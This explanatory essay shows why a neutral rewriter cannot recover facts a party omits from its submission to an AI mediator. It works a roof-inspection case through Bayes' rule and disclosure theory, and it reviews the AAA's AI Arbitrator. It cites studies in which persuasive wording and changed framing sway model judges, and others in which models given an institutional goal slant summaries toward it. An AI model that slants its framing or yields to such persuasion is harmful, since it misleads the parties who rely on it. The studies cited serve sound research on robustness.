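# Selective disclosure to AI mediators: why accurate rewriting cannot restore omitted facts

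## A dispute in which every submitted fact is true

An AI mediator is a language model that reads what both sides of a dispute have written and proposes or drafts a resolution. Selective disclosure means sharing some of the true facts one holds and withholding others. Lawyers, sellers and job applicants have long done this, but it is a particular problem for an AI mediator that works only from documents. Such a mediator cannot visit the site or question a witness, so it cannot learn a fact that both parties leave out.

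Each party to the dispute writes a submission, which is a statement with its evidence attached. To stop the better writer from winning on style, a rewriting step restates each submission in neutral words, and the mediator reads only the restated versions. For example, "Three independent experts have praised this roof, and still the owner refuses to pay an honest tradesman" becomes "The roof passed three independent inspections. The owner has not paid." A rewriting is faithful if it keeps every fact in the submission and adds none. Every statement in this dispute is true and every document is genuine, but a party can still leave out a relevant fact it knows, which is called omission.

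A mediator, unlike an arbitrator, proposes an outcome rather than deciding it. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, describe a common view that a mediator should stay neutral and help the parties reach a voluntary agreement. In their experiment, people played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer over a basketball jersey. Some disputes were mediated by OpenAI's GPT-5, some by a novice human, and some had no mediator. GPT-5 reduced negative emotion significantly more than the novices did, and it sent more messages suggesting trade-offs. It did not have to establish whether the buyer had misread the listing. A mediator can often resolve a dispute this way, by trading a refund for a retracted review without determining the facts. That is harder when the fair outcome depends on one disputed fact, such as whether a roof is sound.

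### A working system: the AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, runs a service in which a language model analyzes disputes from the submitted documents, without a hearing. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) reports that the AAA launched this AI Arbitrator in November 2025 and trained it on more than 1,500 annotated construction awards. Despite the name, a human arbitrator issues the final decision.

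Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, both parties must first agree to use the process. The claimant then has ten business days to file a submission, which may contain a written statement, evidence, exhibits and legal authority. The respondent has ten business days to answer in the same form, and the claimant has another ten to reply. There is no hearing, and Rule R-6(c) confines both the software and the human arbitrator to the positions, arguments and evidence in those submissions.

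The parties can check the software's account of the file at two points. When a party uploads exhibits, the software writes a description of each one, which the party can edit, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). Later it summarizes the whole case, and both sides can comment on the summary before the human arbitrator reads it. The software then analyzes the key issues and drafts an award, but the parties see neither, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page.

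The software picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's national roster, and a party can object on grounds such as bias. The arbitrator edits the software's summaries of the key issues, gives feedback on its analysis of them and then receives a draft award with brief reasons. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, which becomes an award only when the arbitrator signs it.

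Critics question the value of this review. Mondaq's overview notes that a first draft tends to set the substance of the final version, and according to an earlier critical commentary on Mondaq, the AAA had published no firm guidance on how thorough the human review must be. These concerns are fair when the draft contains errors, but they matter less for omitted evidence, because an arbitrator who carefully reread every exhibit would still see only what the parties chose to file.

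The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has widened the service. In May 2026, according to National Law Review, it took only construction claims of up to $25,000. The AAA's page now also offers it for two-party, documents-only commercial cases, although Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026), dated 10 November, still describes it as a tool for construction disputes. The AAA's *Release Notes* of July 2026 restrict the platform to monetary claims and rule out binding arbitration in California. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that will forbid arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI from 1 January 2027. Mayer Brown leaves open whether party consent, a narrow class of cases and mandatory human review will satisfy legislatures and courts that want the decision to stay with a human.

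All the checks in this procedure test whether the machine has correctly understood what is in the file. None of the thirteen rules lets a party make its opponent produce a document. Rule R-11 comes closest, but it only lets a party buy copies of papers already on the platform. The rules do require parties to behave honestly, and they allow the American Arbitration Association (AAA) or the arbitrator to settle any situation the rules do not cover. An arbitrator who suspected an omission could therefore perhaps ask about it, but would first need a reason to suspect one. The January update of the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* (2026) describes a feature that flags gaps for the arbitrator when a party misses a deadline, files incomplete information or files nothing. A party that files on time, with every field complete and every exhibit genuine, leaves no such gap, even if it has withheld other documents.

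A companion product may help a party choose which documents to withhold. In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which applies the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to one party's submissions and returns a non-binding simulated decision. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's note to practitioners, suggests using it to trial-run a dispute package. The AAA presents the simulator as a way to assess one's exposure before a formal claim, which is a sensible use. A party could also run it once with all its documents and once with only the favorable ones, then compare the simulated decisions.

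### The roof case

A contractor has replaced a roof and wants $18,000 for the work. The owner says the roof is defective and will not pay. Before looking at any evidence, the mediator's prior probability that the roof is sound is 1/2. An independent inspector passes a sound roof with probability 0.8 and a defective roof with probability 0.4, and the mediator knows both figures.

The contractor holds ten inspection reports, of which four are passes and six are fails. It submits three of the passes and mentions no others. For now, the owner has no report to submit and does not know what the contractor holds.

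An inspection report is verifiable evidence, which a party can withhold but cannot fake. The inspector signed it, and anyone can call the inspector to confirm the result. The contractor's own assurance that the roof is fine does not qualify, since the contractor could write the same sentence about a leaking roof. Verifiability gives the mediator good reason to believe each report it receives, but does not show how many other reports exist.

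How much should three passes move the mediator? Bayes' rule gives the answer. It takes a reader from the prior to the posterior, which is the probability the reader assigns to a claim after seeing the evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that the roof is sound divided by the probability that it is defective:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the roof is sound, divided by the probability of seeing it if the roof is defective. For a pass, the ratio is 0.8/0.4, or 2, so a pass doubles the odds that the roof is sound. For a fail, it is 0.2/0.6, or 1/3, so a fail cuts those odds to a third of what they were. A fail is stronger evidence than a pass because defective roofs pass four inspections in ten, while sound roofs fail only two in ten.

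The ratios of several reports multiply if the inspections are independent given the true state of the roof, meaning that one inspector's mistake does not make another's more likely. If all ten inspectors had worked from the same misleading photograph, multiplying would badly overstate the strength of their evidence. The roof case assumes that they worked separately.

With prior odds of 1, the three passes alone give a likelihood ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The posterior odds that the roof is sound are then 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9, or about 0.89. The full record has four passes and six fails. The passes contribute 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 and the fails contribute (1/3)⁶ = 1/729, so the likelihood ratio is 16/729. The odds are about 46 to 1 against a sound roof, and the probability that it is sound is 16/745, or about 0.02. As a rough check, ten inspections should produce about eight passes if the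 roof is sound and about four if it is defective, and the contractor has four.

| Reports the mediator has read | Odds that the roof is sound | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 |
| Three passes | 8 | 0.89 |
| Four passes | 16 | 0.94 |
| Four passes, three fails | 16/27 | 0.37 |
| Four passes, six fails | 16/729 | 0.02 |

Just three of the six failing reports are enough to push the odds that the roof is sound below even. Suppose the mediator proposes a payment equal to the contract price multiplied by the probability that the roof is sound. It would propose $16,000 based on the three submitted reports, and about $390 based on all ten. Because this is mediation, the owner can refuse the $16,000 proposal, but must decide without knowing about the failing reports either.

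The arithmetic behind the 0.89 is correct. The ratio of 8 would be right if the contractor had commissioned three inspections and all three passed, or if somebody had drawn three reports at random from a larger pile and all three were passes. A random draw of three from this contractor's ten reports would produce three passes only one time in thirty, but a contractor who chooses the reports can produce three passes every time. The face-value reading is wrong because it ignores that the contractor picked the reports for their results. Neutral wording doesn't correct this error, because a faithful rewriting keeps the same three results and so leads to the same 0.89.

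### What the mediator can see of the gap

Whether the omission shows depends on how much the contractor could have submitted. Let N be the number of items of evidence a party holds and K the most it can show. For the contractor, N is 10. If the mediator's form takes at most three inspection reports, K is 3, and submitting the three passes is selection, which means filling the available space with the most favourable items from a larger pool. The form looks complete. If the form takes ten reports, submitting only the three passes is concealment, which means showing less evidence than one could and so leaving a visible gap. The mediator may wonder why seven slots are empty.

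Three passes make more sense as selection. With room to spare, a contractor who expected a face-value reading would have added the fourth pass to gain the increase from 0.89 to 0.94. Real procedures are often vaguer about K than either version of the form. The AAA's rules set no maximum number of exhibits, so a contractor could file all ten reports under them. But without a fixed number of slots, a reader has no empty ones to count, and a reader who does not know N cannot easily tell whether a party is withholding evidence or has none left to submit.

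The mediator might still move from 0.89 towards 0.02 without seeing the other seven reports, by drawing an inference from their absence, relying on the owner to bring them up, or following a procedure that makes the contractor's choice harder to exploit. Each approach has to allow for the possibility that another contractor, with a sound roof, commissioned three inspections, received three passes and submitted them all. After rewriting, that contractor's submission can match this one word for word, and for that contractor 0.89 is the right answer.

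## What neutral rewriting removes and what it leaves

The rewriter in the roof case works from one text, the contractor's submission. It has no access to the roof, or to the seven reports that the contractor kept back. Information about the roof reaches the mediator through a chain:

state of the roof → ten reports → submission with three passes → rewriting

Information theory has a result for chains like this, the data-processing inequality. It concerns mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. If each link depends on the roof only through the link before it, then

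I(roof; rewriting) ≤ I(roof; submission) ≤ I(roof; reports)

Each step can lose information about the roof but cannot add any. The right-hand inequality can fail if a contractor knows things about the roof that no inspector recorded. The left-hand inequality, which is the one that matters for rewriting, still holds in that case.

The rewriter has no information about the roof beyond the submission. Given the submission, the probability that it produces a particular text is therefore the same whether the roof is sound or defective. For a reader who already has the submission, the likelihood ratio of the rewriting is 1, so by Bayes' rule the posterior does not change. Someone who reads only the rewriting cannot know more than someone who reads both texts, and so cannot know more about the roof than someone who reads the submission alone.

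Rewriting can make two different submissions look the same, but it cannot recover a difference that the submissions do not contain. If this contractor and an honest one with only three reports file identical text, the rewriter has the same input in both cases, so its output cannot help the mediator tell them apart.

The inequality sets a ceiling, and a faithful rewriting normally reaches it. Here are two rewordings of the contractor's evidence:

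- "Three independent inspectors examined the roof, and each of them passed it."
- "The roof passed inspection three times. A different independent inspector carried out each inspection."

Both contain three independent passes, so both give the mediator the same posterior as the original submission, 0.89. A faithful rewriter neither drops nor adds information. "The roof has passed independent inspection" drops the number of passes, so the reader can't tell whether the posterior should be 0.67 (one pass), 0.80 (two) or 0.89 (three). "The roof passed every inspection" adds a claim that the contractor never made.

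All this assumes a reader who makes perfect use of the text. A language model may give weight to flattery or confidence that it should ignore, and a plainer text can help such a model judge better. That is a good reason to rewrite submissions, but rewriting can at most help the mediator read the three passes correctly, because it cannot restore the other seven reports.

### Which distortions a rewriter can undo

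*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the ways a language model can mislead into three mechanisms: omission, fabrication (producing false content) and pragmatic distortion (making technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication). The categories draw on philosophical work about human deception, so they apply equally well to a party to a dispute.

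The contractor fabricates nothing but omits facts, which a rewriter cannot restore. Shi and colleagues count both misleading framing and selective evidence as pragmatic distortion, but a rewriter can fix only the framing. The table therefore sorts distortions by what is needed to correct them, which is more useful for an AI mediator, and gives examples of what a contractor might write.

| Way of misleading | Example | Can a faithful rewriter remove it? |
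|---|---|---|
| Tone | "The owner refuses to pay an honest tradesman" | Yes |
| Vague appeal to authority | "Any expert would be proud of this roof" | Yes |
| Narrator's point of view | "I did everything I could for this family" | Yes |
| Order | The passes come first and a missed deadline comes last | Yes |
| Repetition | The same pass appears in four paragraphs | Yes |
| Choice of facts | Three passes, and none of the six fails | No |
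| Choice of comparison | "It leaks less than the old roof did" | No |
| Choice of period | "There were no leaks from May to August" | No |
| Coarse numbers | "95% of the roof is watertight" | No |

Correcting any of the last four requires a fact that the submission lacks. The period from May to August may have been dry, and the leaking 5% may be directly above a bedroom, but a rewriter cannot determine either from the contractor's sentence alone. It can check that each sentence is faithful to its source and still pass on a misleading account. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) draws a similar distinction between the truth of individual fragments and the support they give in combination.

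Language models produce some of these distortions without any instruction to mislead. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) presents a benchmark of 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favor of a decision and three against it. Each of 12 model set-ups summarized the six facts twice, once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal, such as enrolling more families in an insurance plan. The researchers compared the two summaries.

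The institution's goal hardly changed which facts appeared. The share of adverse facts that reached the summary fell from 99.6% to 98.5%. The goal changed how facts were presented much more. Giannouris and colleagues scored the wording of each fact from −1 (against the institution's goal) to 1 (in favor of it), and the average rose by 0.20. In one summary, a family's maximum yearly cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900". The favorable fact in a pair also came first about 11 percentage points more often.

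A rewriter could undo most of this, because when a party gives a language model a fixed set of facts and asks for a write-up, the slant the model adds will mostly be in framing and order. The contractor's omission happens earlier, when the contractor decides which reports to hand over, and *JANUS* does not test that decision because every model received all six facts. The benchmark also measured whether the summaries kept the numbers, and the average losses were small. But if a party writes "the repairs took a while" instead of "the repairs took nineteen days", a rewriter cannot restore the number.

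These results also point to a risk from the rewriter itself, since its operator could give it a goal. When Giannouris and colleagues told two small models to keep every fact without softening or amplifying it, the shift in framing fell by almost two-thirds. Distortion was near zero for most models in the legal scenarios, which is mildly reassuring for a system that handles disputes.

There is much less research on omission than on falsehood. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks of misleading output and found that all 50 test fabrication, nine test omission and three touch on pragmatic distortion. They point out that omission is difficult to benchmark because someone first has to specify what the model should have disclosed. This is easy in the roof case, which stipulates all ten reports. In a real dispute, often only the party that withheld a document knows it exists.

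### How much style moves a model judge

Rewriting can be worthwhile because style affects model judges, though the size of the effect varies a lot with the task.

Mathematics provides a clean test because wording should make no difference to whether an answer is right. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to wrong solutions to maths problems without changing the maths. Fourteen models then scored the solutions from 0 to 5. Among the four judges with the most detailed results, the largest rise was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo was told that a solution followed reasoning it had approved before. Most effects were smaller, and some of the added sentences lowered the score. Appeals to pity raised the score in only 7 of 24 combinations of judge and problem set. Instructing the judges to resist persuasion only partly reduced the effect. None of the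 judges was more recent than GPT-4.1 mini, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

One of the added sentences, "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly," is both an appeal to authority and a factual claim. A faithful rewriter might delete "thoroughly" but would have to keep the rest. It would also have to keep a contractor's statement that a structural engineer approved the design. Rewriting can remove a vague claim that experts would agree, but it must keep a specific claim that an expert did agree, even if the mediator then gives that claim too much weight.

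In legal argument, style and content are harder to separate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave 20 judge set-ups 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed. For each decision, a judge model read one argument for each side, each written by a different advocate model. The study assigned advocates to sides at random, so each would win about half the time if the quality of the argument made no difference. Stronger advocates won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge.

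Suttle and Lillis then had an advocate model argue against a copy of itself, and gave only one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. The side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Only one of the eight differences was individually statistically significant, but the same side is unlikely to have come out ahead all eight times by luck. Part of a strong advocate's advantage therefore seems to come from legal content, which a faithful rewriter must preserve. Neutral wording would probably narrow the gap between good and poor advocates but not close it.

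When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties, the winner also changed in 11% to 58% of trials, and in 11% to 18% for the large proprietary models. Rewriting each submission separately does not remove this effect, because the mediator still reads one of them first. A platform could run the mediator in both orders and compare the results.

Changing the narrator has the largest effect of any change to wording alone. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model edited the posts in several ways, and four other models judged who was at fault.

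| Edit to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial changes, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| An added persuasive sentence | 10.8% |
| A new first-person version, without the forum's jargon | 21.3% |
| A third-person version | 27.3% |

For comparison, the judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of the posts when they read the same unedited text three times. The effect of trivial changes is within that range, but that of a third-person version is well outside it.

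A third-person version is close to what a neutral rewriter produces, so neutral rewriting can change a verdict by itself. Changing the viewpoint shifted verdicts from blaming one party toward blaming both or neither. These conflicts have no agreed right answer, so it is impossible to tell whether the new verdicts were better. If the same shift occurs in disputes, an AI mediator that reads neutral rewritings may propose splits that are more even than the evidence justifies. This is speculative, and the judges were again older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

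Rewriting in the third person still has benefits. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared seven models' responses to opinions in the first and third person. The models were on average 13.6% more sycophantic, meaning readier to go along with the opinion, when it was in the first person. Changing "I am sure the roof is sound" to "The contractor is sure the roof is sound" should therefore make a model less likely to go along with it. Rewriting can also protect a party from its own rhetoric. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a narrator insist on having done nothing wrong, the judges became slightly more likely to blame that narrator. The contractor's line about an honest tradesman might backfire in the same way, and a neutral version would prevent that.

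One of the trivial edits in that experiment deleted a sentence from the post, but the deletion had to leave the core of the conflict intact. It therefore doesn't show that omissions like the contractor's, which removes the six reports that would decide the case, do little harm. We found no direct test of rewriting against omission, but one would be simple to run. Researchers could give a model mediator either all ten reports or only the three passes, in the contractor's own words or in neutral ones, and compare the four payments it proposes. Neutral wording might well change the payment based on three passes, but if the data-processing argument is right, that change would not depend on what the missing reports contain.

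### Hints that rewriting can erase

A faithful rewrite can change an ideal reader's posterior, because the original wording sometimes contains clues beyond the facts it states. Suppose the contractor writes, "The three inspections on which we rely were all passes." A careful reader may wonder about inspections the contractor does not rely on. A neutral rewriter produces "The roof passed three inspections", which keeps every stated fact but loses that hint.

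Removing such phrasing could change a reader's estimate. Suppose that, among contractors who submit three passes, those with defective roofs use it twice as often as those with sound roofs. A reader who knew this and saw the phrasing would halve the odds that the roof is sound from 8:1 to 4:1, which lowers the probability from 0.89 to 0.80. After rewriting, the same reader would stay at 0.89. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which allows a rewriting to carry less information than the submission.

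This has not been shown for disputes, but studies of other kinds of text make it plausible. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) examined systems that rewrite conversations into stored memories for an AI agent. These systems can keep a claim but drop its hedge or source, turning a rumor about a promotion into a plain statement of someone's access rights. Kwon wrote a program to check for this, and it flagged 5 of 8 hearsay memories from one widely available system. The sample is tiny, and about one flag in four is a false alarm. Kwon also found that the problem was rare in business email, and a dispute submission may resemble business email more than gossip.

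Checking a rewriter for such losses is difficult because no list covers every way to hedge. On text that other researchers had annotated, Kwon's word lists caught 94% of negations but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions to a source. Asking a language model about each sentence caught more hedges and attributions, but not all of them.

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, found a related weakness in three more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to state a political party's position on an issue from a supplied passage. On the German part of the test, they scored 97% when the passage was clear and 85% when the researchers had made it vague. Only 61% of the answers to vague passages mentioned the limits of the evidence, and about a quarter added claims that the passage did not support. A rewriter with the same weakness would turn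 a contractor's evasive sentence into a firm one.

The rewriter could partly remedy this by attributing claims to their source. "The contractor submitted three inspection reports, and each records a pass" is as neutral as "The roof passed three inspections", but it doesn't suggest that the three reports are the whole record. This would help most against careless parties. A contractor determined to hide the failing reports can have a language model remove any evasive phrasing before filing, leaving no hint of the omission for the rewriter to preserve.

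A more ambitious rewriter could add a note, such as "The submission does not state how many inspections took place." This might well be useful, but it would go beyond paraphrasing by adding a statement that the contractor did not make, based on a view of what a complete submission should contain. Someone has to choose that standard, and the choice can favor one side. A note that mentions inspections but not the owner's maintenance of the roof would raise doubt only about the contractor. An honest contractor with only three reports would also receive the same note as one hiding six failed inspections.

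The argument for adding notes also lacks direct evidence so far. A note could help a mediator who would otherwise take the three passes at face value, if models can notice such gaps and respond to them sensibly. But the rewriter derives the note from the submission, so the data-processing inequality applies to the note too. New information about this roof would have to come from outside the submission, for example from asking the contractor how many inspections there were.

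## The view that a sceptical mediator can infer what is missing

Suppose the mediator learns, perhaps from the local building office's log, that there were ten inspections. The form has room for all ten reports, but the contractor submits only three, all passes. According to an argument that economists developed in the early 1980s, the mediator needs no more documents. The contractor wants to be paid, so it would have submitted the other seven reports if they were favorable. Sceptical inference means treating evidence that a party could have shown but didn't as unfavorable to that party.

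*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are inside, and the label may be vague but not false. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty. Similarly, when everyone knows there were ten inspections, submitting three passes amounts to claiming "at least three passes", and a sceptical mediator should conclude that exactly three passed.

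### Why silence comes to mean the worst

The proof is easiest to follow for contractors who submit nothing. Suppose that every possible contractor with ten reports, from zero passes to ten, stays silent at first. The mediator learns nothing from their silence, so its probability that a silent contractor's roof is sound stays at 0.50. But a contractor with seven passes would raise that probability to 0.83 by filing all ten reports, so it files them, as does every contractor with a better record. Now only contractors with six passes or fewer stay silent. A mediator that understands this lowers its estimate for them to 0.113, which gives the best of the remaining contractors a reason to file.

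| Contractors still silent | Posterior after silence | Who gains by filing all ten reports, and the posterior they get |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | Seven or more passes (0.83 or higher) |
| Six passes or fewer | 0.113 | Six passes (0.44) and five passes (0.116) |
| Four passes or fewer | 0.010 | Four passes (0.021) |
| Three passes or fewer | 0.0023 | Three passes (0.0036) |
| Two passes or fewer | 0.0005 | Two passes (0.0006) |
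| One pass or none | 0.00009 | One pass (0.0001) |
| No passes | 0.00002 | Nobody |

Economists call this unraveling. It cannot stop halfway, because the posterior after silence is an average of what the silent contractors would each get by disclosing everything. Unless their records are all equally good, the contractor with the best record would get more than that average by disclosing it. In the end only contractors with ten fails have nothing to gain by disclosing, so the mediator can infer ten fails from silence.

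Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version that needs no rounds and also covers partial disclosure. His example is a salesman who can report his data as precisely or as vaguely as he likes, but never falsely. Applied to the roof, the proof has three steps:

1. Any contractor can file its whole record, so none will choose a submission that leaves it with a lower posterior than the whole record would.
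2. If the mediator correctly anticipates how contractors behave, its posteriors must average out to the prior of 0.50 across all contractors. This is true whether they disclose everything or only some of it.
3. If no contractor ends up below its full-record posterior, and the average is the same, then none can end up above it either.

A contractor with four passes therefore gets 0.02 no matter how it arranges its submission. But the proof requires the mediator to respond to what it reads. Milgrom had to rule out a buyer who had decided to ignore every report, because a salesman facing that buyer has no reason to send an informative one.

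A sceptical mediator counts this contractor's seven missing reports as fails. The likelihood ratio is then 2³ × (1/3)⁷ = 8/2187, so the posterior is about 0.004, and the proposed payment falls from $16,000 to about $66. The contractor would have done better to include its fourth pass. Adding it turns a presumed fail into a pass, which multiplies the odds by six and raises the posterior to 0.02 and the payment to about $390. The mediator has now reached the same result as the full record gives, without reading any failing reports. Filing the six fails would not change that result, since the mediator already counts them.

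If this works, the mediator does not need a site visit or a history of dealings with this contractor, because it draws the inference from the contractor's incentives. It may not need an opponent with evidence either, so it may not matter that the owner has no reports to submit. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated, well informed about the relevant variables and aware of what the interested party wants.

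Grossman's result also implies that, where disclosure is free and buyers can check it, consumer law only needs to ban lying, and a further law compelling disclosure adds nothing. The equivalent for an AI mediator would be a procedure that punishes forged exhibits but never orders anyone to produce a document. The American Arbitration Association's rules for its AI Arbitrator are already close to that.

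### What the argument assumes

Unraveling depends on five conditions:

- The mediator knows that the contractor holds the missing evidence.
- The contractor cannot fake evidence.
- Submitting evidence costs nothing, and there is room for all of it.
- The mediator knows which outcome the contractor wants.
- The mediator is sceptical, and the contractor expects it to be.

The roof case easily satisfies some of these conditions. The inspectors signed their reports, uploading a file takes almost no money or effort, and the contractor obviously wants the money. It is much less certain that the mediator knows what the contractor has. Milgrom acknowledged that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he suggested that later work should allow for a number of items that nobody can verify.

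The posterior is very sensitive to how many inspections the mediator believes there were. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) shows that a reader becomes more sceptical when it expects the party to hold more evidence. In the roof case, each additional missing report cuts the odds to a third. Three submitted passes give a posterior of 0.73 if the mediator believes there were four inspections, 0.47 for five, 0.09 for seven and 0.004 for ten. An honest contractor who commissioned three inspections and filed all three passes deserves a posterior of 0.89, but a mediator who wrongly believes there are seven more reports will offer that contractor $66. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews several models in which unraveling fails because the reader is unsure how much evidence the party has and the party cannot prove that it has no more.

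### Adverse inference in courts and arbitration

Courts reasoned this way long before economists did. In Armory v Delamirie, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and the shop refused to return them. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should presume it was of the finest quality and set the damages accordingly. This was the worst presumption for the goldsmith, who could have avoided it by producing the jewel if it was worth less.

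Lawyers now call such a conclusion an adverse inference. In international arbitration, the International Bar Association's rules on taking evidence allow a tribunal to infer that a missing document would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. The tribunal must first have ordered the party to produce the document, or the other side must have requested it and the party must not have objected in time. The party must also have given no satisfactory explanation. Even then, the tribunal does not have to draw the inference.

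These conditions serve much of the same purpose as the economists' assumptions. A request must identify a document or a narrow category of documents and give reasons to think the other side has them, which addresses possession. The party also learns from the request or order that the document matters, so a failure to produce it is more likely to be deliberate. The chance to explain protects a party that never had the document or no longer has it.

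A mediator could follow the same steps with the contractor. It could ask for the seven remaining inspection reports by name, set a deadline and invite an explanation for any that the contractor cannot supply. If the contractor provides neither reports nor an explanation, the mediator can reasonably count all seven as fails. Doing so without asking first would be harsher than the International Bar Association's rules allow a tribunal to be.

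Since the contractor can refuse a proposal, a mediator could use a sceptical one to ask for the missing reports: "I would suggest $66, assuming the other seven inspections were fails. If that is wrong, please send the reports." A contractor with better reports would have good reason to send them.

### A party that has lost its evidence

Some contractors with better reports cannot send them. Suppose a second contractor's roof passed eight of ten inspections. The full record would give a posterior of 0.97 and a payment of about $17,400, but a flood in the office destroyed five of the passing reports. The contractor files the remaining three passes and two fails and explains what happened. A sceptical mediator counts the five lost reports as fails, which makes three passes and seven fails and gives a posterior of 0.004. This contractor therefore receives $66, the same as the contractor who hid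 most of its reports.

A defender of sceptical inference can reply that inspection reports are usually replaceable. The inspectors probably kept copies, and even if they didn't, they can confirm their results by phone. A contractor who says that five passing reports are gone but won't name the inspectors deserves some suspicion. This is a good answer for evidence from a third party, but it doesn't help with evidence that only one party ever had, such as photographs of the roof timbers taken before the tiles covered them.

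The mediator could instead believe the explanation and ignore the five lost reports. Three passes and two fails give odds of 8 to 9 and a posterior of 0.47, or about $8,500. That is only half of what the contractor deserves, because the flood happened to destroy only good reports. Believing the explanation would also let dishonest contractors benefit from lying. One with three passes and seven fails could hide five of the fails, blame a flood, and get 0.47 instead of 0.004.

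American federal courts have had to choose between these errors for lost emails and other electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may presume that lost information was unfavorable only if it finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information, and carelessness is not enough. The rule protects the contractor with the flooded office, but it also lets some parties get away with destroying records when nobody can prove why they did it.

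Which error is worse depends mostly on how often parties really lose evidence. If floods are rare and false claims of floods are common, a sceptical mediator will be right far more often than wrong, and its scepticism gives contractors a reason to keep copies. That does little for the contractor who gets $66 for a sound roof, so a mediator should at least check with the inspectors before proposing such a figure.

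### Evidence that could cut either way

A passing inspection helps the contractor, but in a dispute over several issues it may be unclear which side a fact would help. Suppose the owner also wants compensation for delay, and the contractor doesn't submit its site diary. The diary might show that heavy rain stopped work for two weeks, which would excuse the delay but also suggest that the timbers got wet. A mediator who wants to assume the worst about the contractor has to decide whether to do so on the delay or on the timbers.

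The theory can handle some of this. Products in Grossman's model can differ in many characteristics, and he ranks them by a single number, the price a buyer would pay. A mediator could similarly work out the payment it would propose for each thing the diary might say, then assume the version that leads to the lowest payment. This works if the contractor cares only about the total and the mediator can list the possibilities. Both conditions are demanding, but a language model is fairly well suited to listing the possibilities.

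In other cases, disclosing the evidence would hurt the party whatever it showed. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, give the example of an incumbent politician who learns which of two equally likely possibilities is true: that a left-wing challenger would suit the voter better, or that a right-wing one would. Electing the better-suited challenger is worth 1 to the voter, electing the other is worth 0 and keeping the incumbent is worth 0.9. An uninformed voter keeps the incumbent, because a challenger picked at random is worth only 0.5 on average. The incumbent therefore wants to stay silent whichever challenger is better.

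Unraveling cannot start here because no version of the incumbent gains by speaking. The voter can change this only by taking silence to mean, with at least 90% probability, that one particular state holds, such as the left-wing challenger being better. But an incumbent who had learned the opposite would have stayed silent for the same reason. Gieczewski and Titova consider such a lopsided belief implausible, and the equilibrium test they propose rules it out.

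Something similar could happen if the roof leaked from one of two places and the contractor had an engineer's report identifying which. If the mediator knew the place, it would propose that the contractor repair it for free. If it didn't know, it would propose a small discount, since repairing the wrong place would be a waste. The contractor would prefer to withhold the report wherever the leak was. The mediator could therefore infer that the contractor would rather not do the repair, but not where the leak was.

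This objection limits sceptical inference but does not rule it out. In a second example from Gieczewski and Titova, a seller wants to reveal that its product is high-quality, but any information about another, irrelevant feature would hurt the seller. Their test selects the outcome in which a seller with a good product reveals its quality and stays silent about the other feature. A mediator can likewise be sceptical about the missing inspection reports, where the contractor's motive for withholding them is clear, and draw no conclusion about the location of the leak.

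A party can also withhold evidence because the evidence is misleading. One of the six fails might come from an inspector who examined the old garage roof by mistake, and the contractor might know this but be unable to prove it. *The Limits of Verifiability* studies parties who know more than their evidence can prove. Full disclosure of evidence is neither stable nor efficient when their interests are close enough to the reader's, but tying claims to evidence helps communication when their interests diverge enough. The second case probably applies to a contractor who wants $18,000 regardless of the state of the roof, so the mediator should generally insist on the evidence and let the contractor explain the inspector's mistake.

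### How far to read a party's motives

Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, raise a deeper worry about drawing conclusions from what parties choose to submit. They distinguish two signals in a piece of evidence. The face-value signal comes from the existence of the evidence. For example, if an inspector passes sound roofs twice as often as defective ones, a pass is evidence that the roof is sound. The litigant-type signal comes from the party's decision to submit the evidence, which may reveal something about what the party privately knows. A court needs an accurate idea of how different kinds of party behave to interpret that decision correctly.

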